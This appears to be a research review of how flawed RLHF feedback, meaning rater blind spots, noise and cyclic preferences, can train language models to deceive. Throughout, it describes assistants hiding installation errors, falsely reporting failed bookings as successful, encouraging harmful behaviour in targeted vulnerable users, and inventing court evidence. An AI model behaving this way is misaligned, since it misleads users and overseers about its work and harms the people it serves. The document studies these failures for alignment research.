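Overjustification sounds like an odd problem because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

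### When hiding errors pays

In the main example, the assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The assistant can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with the error messages redirected so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. A success appears in the log either way. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA installation earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, plus an extra h points if the failure is hidden.

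If the log ends after the drivers, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose she thinks it hid a failure with probability p_hide. The silent log then looks worth 1 − p_hide × (5 + h), while a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding errors looks better than logging them if

$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5+h}$$

With h = 1, training rewards concealment unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The table shows the average values when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

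| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, p_hide = 50% | Apparent value, p_hide = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks one point better to the rater than logging them, but is actually half a point worse. The rater overestimates hiding errors by 1.5 points, so it counts as deceptive inflation. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.2, an assistant that initially hid errors in 1% of its attempts and logged them in the rest would hide them in 60% after training. At 90% suspicion, training selects the honest policy.

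But suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the drivers, for 1 point. A rater with 50% suspicion still trains it to hide errors. A rater with 90% suspicion values the silent log at −4.4, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the errors, for an average of −2.5 points. This is overjustification, because the assistant attempts the installation only because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

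In this case, standard training doesn't lead to the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one leaves a better log.

Lang and colleagues tested the first case, where the chance of success is 50%, by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices. The learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

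### Needless logs

In the opposite example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation earns 5 points and a failed one loses 1. By default, the log shows failures but not successes. The assistant can use a verbose option to show successes, but this clutters the log and loses 1 point.

If half of the attempts succeed, a default installation is worth 2 points more on average than stopping after Python, and a verbose one is worth 1.5 more. But a silent log could mean either that a default installation succeeded or that none was attempted. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, the log looks worth just half a point, and training selects the verbose installation. If the rater puts that chance above 30%, training selects stopping after Python. At 90%, stopping looks worth 4.5 points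 because the rater is nearly sure that NumPy is installed.

Whatever the rater believes, she never gets the default installation she would want, because stopping always leaves the silent log, while a default installation leaves it only when it succeeds. A trusting rater gets an assistant that skips the work and takes credit for it, while a suspicious rater gets needless logs but no false belief about what happened. Blind spots can therefore cause training to produce a worse policy without making that policy deceptive.

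### The theorem

Lang and colleagues prove that if the trained policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training maximises apparent value with no KL penalty.

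The proof is short. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals the apparent value minus the true value, and the same holds for averages over a policy's runs. The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy and a lower true value, so it has a larger gap between the two. Hence

$$\big(\bar E^+_{\text{trained}} - \bar E^+_{\text{best}}\big) + \big(\bar E^-_{\text{best}} - \bar E^-_{\text{trained}}\big) > 0$$

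At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation has risen along with apparent value, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has fallen along with true value, which is overjustification. The same result applies to DPO.

The theorem allows for blind spots that do not lead to deception. With an even chance of success and 90% suspicion, the CUDA rater has a blind spot and still gets an honest assistant. Overestimates can also occur without deception. In another of the paper's examples, the rater overrates the best available action because it looks the same as an even better outcome, but training would have chosen that action even without her false belief.

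Real assistants may have more opportunities to mislead than this model allows. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, so their model excludes assistants that describe their own results, such as one that manages your savings and tells you they are growing.

### Why tolerance for noise does not help

The CUDA rater's values never conflict, and removing her Boltzmann errors would not help. Even if she always picked the log that looked better to her, she would still prefer a silent log to a visible failure whenever her suspicion was below the threshold.

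Correcting for random errors does not help either. At 50% suspicion, she rates the silent log 2 points above the visible failure, so she picks the hidden failure 88% of the time. If she knew what had happened, she would rate the hidden failure 1 point below the visible one and pick it only 27% of the time. Suppose 20% of her picks are also flipped at random. The recorded rate falls from 88% to 73%, and a perfect correction for the flips only brings it back to 88%. To get to 27%, the learner would need information about what she failed to see.

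Lang and colleagues use an example like the following to show that standard RLHF can miss the best action whatever the rater picks. Suppose action C usually has an excellent result, but action B always has a mediocre result that looks the same to the rater. C also occasionally has a different-looking result, which action A always produces. Training selects B if the rater's picks favour the look that B and C share, because B always has that look, and it selects A if they favour the other look.

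### A rater who knows the policy

The problem disappears, on average, if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about the evidence. If she knows that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides errors, a silent log can only mean a hidden failure, worth −5. With an even chance of success, she correctly values this policy at 3 points and prefers the honest policy, which is worth 3.5. She may still misjudge individual runs of a less predictable policy, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

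Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Raters' knowledge of the policy can also go out of date as training changes the policy. In the standard method, the reward model is fitted to judgments raters made before the final policy existed, so its scores depend on what the raters believed about earlier versions.

### Modelling what the rater believes

A learner could instead use a model of the rater's beliefs to work out which values would have produced her choices. In the NumPy example, this recovers the right answer. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a successful installation. The learner can find the value of Python alone by comparing visible NumPy failures with and without Python. The silent log looks worth 0.5 points more than Python alone, so a successful installation must be worth 0.5/0.1, or 5 points. Training on that value selects the default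 installation.

The learner doesn't need to know her belief exactly. If it assumed 12% instead of 10%, it would value a default success at about 4.2 points, still above the 4 points for a verbose one. But if it assumed 20%, it would value a default success at 2.5 points and choose the verbose installation. Lang and colleagues prove that if knowing the exact beliefs would be enough to determine the values, then small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

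In the CUDA example, even exact beliefs would not do so. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant redirected the error messages, so her picks depend only on the average of the values she gives the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally likely, 10 points for each would explain her picks, but so would −10 for success with normal logging and 30 for success with errors redirected. A learner that settled on the second pair would have a strong incentive to redirect errors.

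Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined. A change to the values of runs belongs to the ambiguity if some assignment of rewards to states could produce it and if it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. In one of their examples, values that fit the rater's picks perfectly lead to an even worse policy than ignoring the blind spot would.

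The researchers tested belief modelling in four settings where standard training had failed, two for each installation task. When the learner was given the simulated rater's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of them. It still hid errors in the fourth, a CUDA setting with an even chance of success and 50% suspicion. The theory predicted ambiguity in the other CUDA setting too, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck.

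Real people don't form beliefs about every state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore extends the theory to beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. An output's apparent value is the sum, over all features, of how strongly the rater believes the feature is present times how much she cares about it. The main theory assumes she can report this value as a number, to keep the mathematics simple.

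In one example, a rater evaluates four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since she never thinks she is seeing a vulnerability, her ratings don't show how much she dislikes them. A learner could even conclude that vulnerabilities are good. Adding a block with a vulnerability she notices fixes this. Suppose she rates a valid block at 3 points and an otherwise identical one with an obvious vulnerability at −7. The learner can infer that she would deduct 10 points for a vulnerability, and lower the score of the block whose vulnerability she missed.

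More generally, the ratings determine the value of every output if each output's true features are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed she saw in her examples. The learner can use a broader model of her beliefs than the exact one, as long as it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity about those values. A broader model may leave more ambiguity, however.

This is a promising way to use a few well-understood examples to correct many misunderstood ones. But the learner has to know that the code contains a vulnerability and that the rater missed it, and finding hidden flaws is a large part of the original problem. The paper hypothesizes that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, could supply this information.

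*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback in hindsight, because they are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about predictions, and so are harder to influence. A user who tries to run CUDA will discover that the installation failed, even if the log showed no errors. Hindsight feedback would help less with a security flaw that nobody discovers for years.

### Beliefs about the system's ability

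Raters can also not know what a system will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive along a cliff edge or take a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but if a rater wrongly assumes perfect driving and favors that road, the trained car may go over the edge.

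The damage has a proven limit in a simplified setting with error-free preferences. If the rater misjudges the long-term value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 points could cause a loss of up to 20 points.

In a simulation on a small grid, the agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters made different assumptions about how often. Correct assumptions gave the best results at three of the four noise levels. At the other level, 10%, the agent did better with raters who assumed it never moved at random.

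Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. All participants then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the reverse, which Dandekar and colleagues class as a small effect. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. Still, because people were assigned at random, the videos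 probably caused the difference between the two groups. A developer who saw only the choices might have mistaken it for a difference in taste.

### Blind spots that look like inconsistency

A rater with fixed values can appear to contradict herself if she sees different facts at different times. Suppose the CUDA rater compares a hidden failure with a visible one, again with h = 1. On some days she sees only the logs, and her suspicion is 50%. On other days, a monitoring tool also shows her whether the assistant redirected its errors.

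| What the rater sees | How often she picks the hidden failure | Chance that two of her picks conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the log, every time | 88% | 21% |
| Everything, every time | 27% | 39% |
| One or the other, at random | 57% | 49% |

In the last row, her answers on a retest would look almost like guesses. But most of the additional contradictions come from changes in what she sees, and her pooled picks still favour the hidden failure. A developer who attributed the contradictions to a random flip rate of 40% and corrected for it would make things worse, because the correction would turn her observed 57% into an estimated true preference of 87% for the hidden failure.

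A developer who knew what she had seen each time could learn from her contradictions that she changes her mind when she sees more, and then rely on her better-informed judgments. If she saw only the log every time, her picks would be the most consistent of the three cases and would reward hiding errors most strongly. Consistency is therefore poor evidence that raters see enough.

Raters' knowledge can also change while they work. If the CUDA rater has only the logs but learns halfway through that the assistant often redirects its errors, her suspicion might rise from 50% to 95%. She would then pick the hidden failure only 33% of the time, down from 88%. A dataset with both sets of judgments would look inconsistent even though her values had stayed the same.

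Raters who see different facts will seem to want different things, and a reward model without information about what each rater saw cannot tell this apart from a real difference in values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a system cannot observe a person's beliefs and goals. A reward model that uses only the current observation may then treat two situations as identical even though the person would judge them differently. The paper proposes estimating the hidden information from the whole history of the interaction.

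Developers could test whether a blind spot is causing inconsistency by showing the same raters the same outputs again, with all the relevant facts provided. If most of the contradictions disappeared, missing information would be the likely cause. Those that remained could be slips or real differences in what people want. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the inconsistency in the large preference datasets comes from limits on what raters could see. Most of these datasets record which answer a rater chose, but not how much of it they read or which claims they checked.

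## Experiments that trained models on flawed feedback

Researchers can choose what the feedback in an experiment takes into account and then check what the model learns. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and had people judge the trained models' outputs. Their paper is the best-known evidence that RLHF can teach a model to convince people of wrong answers, though it has since drawn serious criticism.

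### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of the benchmark's tests for the problem, an average of 34.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they used a rule that gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different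 people's verdicts.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged code had ten minutes per program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
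|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval came almost entirely from outputs that looked better but weren't. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the original model's (540 seconds), so they had not become lazier.

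The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing, its quotations were more selective, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test evaluators thought to try. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors people look for first.

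The programming reward was consistent, because the same program always got the same score. Its flaw was that it ignored all but two of the tests. So consistent feedback can still train a policy to mislead real people.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers in the reading task and programs that passed every test in the programming task. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than in the main experiment. The programming result is more informative because the programming rewards in the two experiments differed only in the number of tests used. The reading control also stopped rewarding the arguments, so the model had no incentive to make them convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

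### A reward model that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code behind these results. It reports that the reading task's reward models were given only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

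The policy usually lacked the information too. The code cut each prompt to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to determine the answer. In reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

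A policy in this position has few ways to raise its reward other than arguing more persuasively. It may still have been able to learn something about the right answers, since correctness improved in Wen and colleagues' control experiment, which presumably used the same shortened passages.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Access to the full story therefore mattered a great deal, though this comparison does not show whether it mattered more for the policy or the reward model.

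The replication covers only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had disappeared, even in the version without the full story, because the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. But a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. The original evidence of misleading behaviour came from human judges, and without them we can't tell whether the new model's wrong answers would have fooled anyone.

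The programming results are less vulnerable to the criticism. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

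Wen's team replies in the same post that it deliberately withheld the passage to simulate people who don't have time to check long documents. It also notes that popular training software often shortens inputs. The critics object that the paper never mentioned these choices and that a company would treat them as serious bugs.

Both sides agree that the reward model could not see the passage. The critique's main remedy was to supply missing information rather than make anyone's judgments more consistent, so it supports the view that blind spots cause misleading behaviour. But the 24-point rise in false approvals is a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary RLHF, where reward models normally see the whole prompt.

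### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that used feedback from users instead of paid raters. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, played by language models that also scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

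In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The false claim meets the definition of deception used here because it earned a high rating only if the user believed it.

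The researchers tried to prevent this with a second model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. It had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, which the second model often failed to detect. Bookings in this setting always fail, so the experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour but doesn't measure how common it would be in a real service.

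The therapy setting is the clearest experimental case of a policy using differences between raters. Simulated users describe a problem such as gambling or an urge to steal. Some rate the chatbot highly when it encourages the behavior, while the rest prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% of users wanted encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still advised the others appropriately.

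It is less clear that the chatbot was deceiving these users. One version told a pharmacist that taking medication to sell for gambling money was borrowing, not stealing. A user might believe this or just enjoy hearing the excuse. Williams and colleagues measured only ratings and harmful behaviour, which do not distinguish the two cases.

When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It also quite often showed that it was willing to manipulate users, supposedly for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of a plan.

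### The policy needs clues about who is judging

Targeting 2% of users raises the average rating only if the policy can identify them fairly well. If these users rate encouragement 3 points above sound advice and everyone else rates it 3 points below, a chatbot that encouraged everyone would lower its average rating by 2.88 points.

Suppose a phrase appears in messages from 90% of the users who want encouragement and 1% of the others. About 65% of the people who write the phrase want encouragement, so encouraging everyone who writes it raises their average rating by 0.9 points. If 5% of the others wrote it instead of 1%, the share who want encouragement would fall to 27%, and encouraging everyone who wrote it would lower their average rating by 1.4 points.

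In the main experiment, the clues were notes about each user's character, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues also varied the clues, with half of the users rewarding encouragement:

| Difference between the two groups of users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in what they write, no notes | Learned to target faster than with the character notes |
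| Subtle differences in what they write, no notes | Struggled to tell them apart after one message, but not in conversations with two turns |
| None in the opening message | Behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded it and 20% with the others |
| Favourite colour, red or blue | Learned to target faster than with the character notes |

The favourite-colour result shows that the policy can learn to treat vulnerable users differently without understanding why they are vulnerable. Any visible feature that predicts their ratings is enough. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot could tell the two groups apart only from the rest of the conversation, and it made many more mistakes. The table does not include a version with identical users and only one message each, in which the policy could not learn to treat the two groups differently.

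Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder for a policy to target, because it usually has no information about them unless they write the prompts themselves.

Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

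*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that assistants trained on their own conversations with simulated users and those users' feedback became significantly less honest when 10% of the users were biased. The users' biased views could appear in the conversation, so the assistants in this experiment also had clues about who was judging them.

### Persuading a simulated juror

The most recent of these experiments rewards a model directly for changing what someone believes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,221 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model acts as prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. The prosecutor receives a list of evidence and is supposed to use only that. Its reward is the rise in the juror's reported probability of conviction,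 plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

The trained prosecutors were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. With a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The behaviour carried over to conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

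After training, the smaller prosecutor invented evidence more often when the juror was more sceptical. It did so in 73% of cases when the juror's belief started at 50%, and in nearly all cases when that belief started at 10%. Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 arguments and found that false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief, even after they allowed for differences between cases. The reward did nothing to discourage lying, but it did not require it either, since logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief.

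The feedback came from a single juror model, so there was no disagreement between raters. The flaw was a blind spot if the juror could not compare the claims with the evidence, or a systematic error if it could but accepted invented claims anyway.

Wei and colleagues count an invented claim as deception only if the prosecutor recognises that the evidence doesn't support it, and otherwise call it hallucination. As training continued, the models got worse at recognising the same invented claims when asked to judge them. Under the broader definition used here, an invented claim can be deceptive whether or not the prosecutor recognises it as unsupported, if training reinforced it because the juror believed it.

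The researchers also trained the prosecutors to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this, but used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. Lowering the reward each time a prosecutor used such a tactic reduced the number of tactics by more than half, though the prosecutors also became less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. So a model can learn to recognise a false claim and still make it if the reward does not penalise it.

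*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that a small model trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading two others. It had evidently learned something that worked on all three, which could be a shared weakness or better arguments.

### What other experiments add

*RLHS* comes closest to changing only what evaluators know. A model simulates the user's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator sees both before giving feedback. Models trained with this simulated hindsight performed better than models trained without it. When models were trained without it, users could be very satisfied at the end of a conversation that then led them to make a poor decision.

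A systematic error doesn't always change the policy's behaviour, either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that planted biases in a judge model. Biases towards certain words and towards self-praise each led to reward hacking on both datasets, but a tone bias on one dataset and a format bias on the other did not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, suggests one reason: a policy can't exploit an error that its outputs never trigger.

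### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have measured deception after varying how often raters contradict each other while keeping their blind spots and systematic errors the same. Shen, Wu and others have reversed labels at random, but they measured accuracy, scores and win rates, not whether the models misled anyone. Wen, Williams and Wei measured misleading behaviour, but none of them varied random error on its own.

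The missing experiment needs four groups of training runs. Raters would judge the same outputs either with all the relevant facts or with some of them hidden. In each case, the researchers would train one group of policies on the original labels and another on the same labels with 20% reversed at random. All four groups would use the same starting model, prompts, number of comparisons and KL penalty.

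The beach-date example gives a prediction for each group. As before, the starting model invents the three-year relationship 1% of the time and the penalty weight β is 0.2. Raters prefer the false summary 80% of the time if they cannot see the original post and 20% of the time if they can. The table shows how often the ideal policy would write the false summary.

| What raters see | Original labels | 20% of labels reversed |
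|---|---|---|
| The original post and the summaries | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Only the summaries | 91% | 30% |

When raters see the post and 20% of their labels are reversed, the formula predicts that the false summary's share will fall from 1% to 0.02%. If inconsistency alone trained deception, the share should rise. The predicted share is still more than 20 times what it would be without reversals, so a researcher who compared only the trained policies might conclude that inconsistency encourages deception. Training discourages the false summary in both cases, but less strongly when the labels are noisy. Researchers should therefore also compare each trained policy with the starting model.

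The formula predicts that reversing labels would lower the false summary's share from 91% to 30% when raters can't see the post. The more moderate claim that inconsistency makes blind spots more dangerous implies the share should rise. Part of the predicted fall comes from weaker training, which a lower β would offset. The researchers should therefore compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, as well as policies trained with the same penalty.

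Wen and colleagues' programming experiment already provides something close to the two groups without reversals. One reward was based on two tests and the other on all of them, and neither had random errors. Researchers could create the groups with reversals by randomly flipping 20% of each reward's results. They would need people only to evaluate the finished programs, and should give the policy the full problem descriptions this time.

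The researchers could measure deception by showing evaluators the missing facts after they judge an output and counting how often the evaluators withdraw their approval. It would also help to separately examine questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, so that a gain in accuracy doesn't obscure whether the model's errors have become more convincing.

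Experiments also need to measure how inconsistent the feedback is, because showing raters more facts can change this, as it did in the CUDA example. If the groups start with different levels of inconsistency, reversing the same share of labels in each would not make them equally inconsistent.

The researchers should also repeat each run with several kinds of model, because with only one they could easily mistake a peculiarity of that model for an effect of the feedback. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One suggested explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems, since it could reconstruct over half of them from the first 60% of their text.

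A defender of the original argument could object that random reversals are the least dangerous kind of inconsistency. To test a more dangerous kind, the researchers could divide the raters into two groups that want different things and, in only some of the runs, tell the policy which group will judge. This information should lead to deception only in the runs with hidden facts, and only if the two groups disagree about those facts.

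## Whether an evaluator with incoherent preferences can be deceived

A deceptive output usually looks better to the rater than it is. This description seems to require a fact about how good the output is by the rater's own standards. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there may be no such fact, and it is unclear what "better than it is" could mean. A sceptic might conclude that nobody can deceive such a rater, and that it makes no sense to say her feedback trains deception.

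### Definitions based on value

The sceptic is right about some definitions. Deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues define it, requires each output y to have a fixed true value G(y) alongside its apparent value G_obs(y). When she compares y with an alternative a, her error about y's lead is

$$\big[G_{\text{obs}}(y) - G(a)\big] - \big[G(y) - G(a)\big] = G_{\text{obs}}(y) - G(y)$$

The alternative cancels out, so she overrates y by the same amount whatever she compares it with.

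This fails for cyclic preferences. Suppose Maria prefers beach holidays to mountain holidays because they are warmer, mountain holidays to city breaks because they are quieter, and city breaks to beach holidays because they offer more to do. She makes each of these choices 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85 under the Bradley–Terry formula. A travel chatbot offers her a city break but describes it as a beach holiday, and she believes it.

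| What Maria compares the offer with | Apparent lead of the offer | True lead of the offer | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mountain holiday | +0.85 | −0.85 | Overrates it by 1.69 |
| A real beach holiday | 0 | +0.85 | Underrates it by 0.85 |
| Another city break | −0.85 | 0 | Underrates it by 0.85 |

The same false belief makes her overrate the offer in one comparison and underrate it in the other two, and the errors add up to zero. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of her comparisons would score all three kinds of holiday the same, so the false description would not change the offer's score.

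We could fix the definition by measuring her error only against the holiday she would otherwise have chosen. The lie would then count as inflation if it kept her from choosing the mountains, but not if it kept her from choosing a real beach.

The problem also arises only for the preferences that form the cycle. Suppose Maria always prefers to pay less for the same trip. If the chatbot quotes €600 for a trip that costs €900, she overrates the trip whatever she compares it with.

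### Definitions based on belief

The main reply to the sceptic is that deception concerns beliefs, not preferences. If Maria thinks the €900 trip costs €600, she is wrong, however confused her taste in holidays is.

Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception this way. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adapt their definition to algorithms. An agent deceives someone if:

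- the person comes to believe something false;
- the agent caused that belief on purpose;
- the agent does not hold the belief itself.

None of these conditions mentions what the person wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a broad consensus on a slightly different version, in which the deceiver intends someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A chatbot that invents a price without having any view of the real one neither believes the price nor thinks it is false, so it can count as deceptive only under the first version.

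Other definitions leave out intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive if it gives someone a false belief and leads them to act in a way that benefits the system. This definition also works for Maria, even though her preferences may be cyclic, because the benefit is to the chatbot. Its reward is a single number, and a higher one is always better for it.

### What "on purpose" requires

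*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why a false belief alone is not enough for deception. It describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the system trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But the false report came from a coin flip and was not chosen for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov adds that biasing the coins towards this outcome would not make the system intentionally deceitful.

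Under the training-based definition used so far, whether the behaviour is deceptive depends on where the bias came from. If training biased the coins because users who didn't know about the trades gave higher ratings, the behaviour is deceptive even though the system has no intentions.

Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report: denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If a model favours only the first, the advantage of misleading people is probably influencing its answers. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, he found some deceptive-looking behaviour that the proposed mechanism did not produce. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

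A similar test would work on the travel chatbot. Researchers could tell it that some customers have a tight budget and others want to spend as much as possible. If it quotes €600 to everyone, its price list may be out of date. If it understates the price to the first group and overstates it to the second, its errors depend on what customers want to hear.

### A false claim, a slanted framing and a choice of order

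The false price can meet all three of Ward's conditions. It fails the third if €600 is also the price in the chatbot's own information, in which case the chatbot has made a mistake.

A true statement can deceive too. In an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. If you conclude that your flight is unusually dangerous, you have a false belief. If you already know how rare crashes are and the stories just frighten you, you have no false belief, so the belief-based definition doesn't apply. Likewise, telling Maria that a resort has 20 dry days in September, rather than telling her it has 10 wet ones, deceives her only if she concludes something false, such as that the resort is drier than the others.

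The order of comparisons is harder to classify. The chatbot could leave the beach until last, which would make Maria much more likely to choose it, as with the three summaries. She has no false belief about any of the holidays, but she may have one about the procedure, for example if she asks how the chatbot chose the order and it falsely answers "at random". If she never thinks about the order, it is hard to find any belief that the chatbot gave her.

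Belief-based definitions also help with the cycle of revisions, where a chatbot replaces summary A with C, then B, then A again. If the user believes the final summary is better than the original, she is wrong whatever her preferences, because the two summaries are identical.

If the chatbot stops at B, she may infer that B beats A, since both changes seemed to be improvements. But in a direct comparison she would choose A 70% of the time, so she would be wrong about her own choices. For a rater with cyclic preferences, only the belief that B is better overall is neither true nor false here.

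### Manipulation and changing what people want

Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't have to create false beliefs. Their four dimensions of manipulation are whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it causes harm. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Steering Maria through an ordering she doesn't notice could therefore be manipulation even if it isn't deception.

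*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to tying manipulation closely to secrecy. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when the target sees what is happening. If so, telling Maria why the chatbot chose the order would remove any deception but not necessarily the manipulation.

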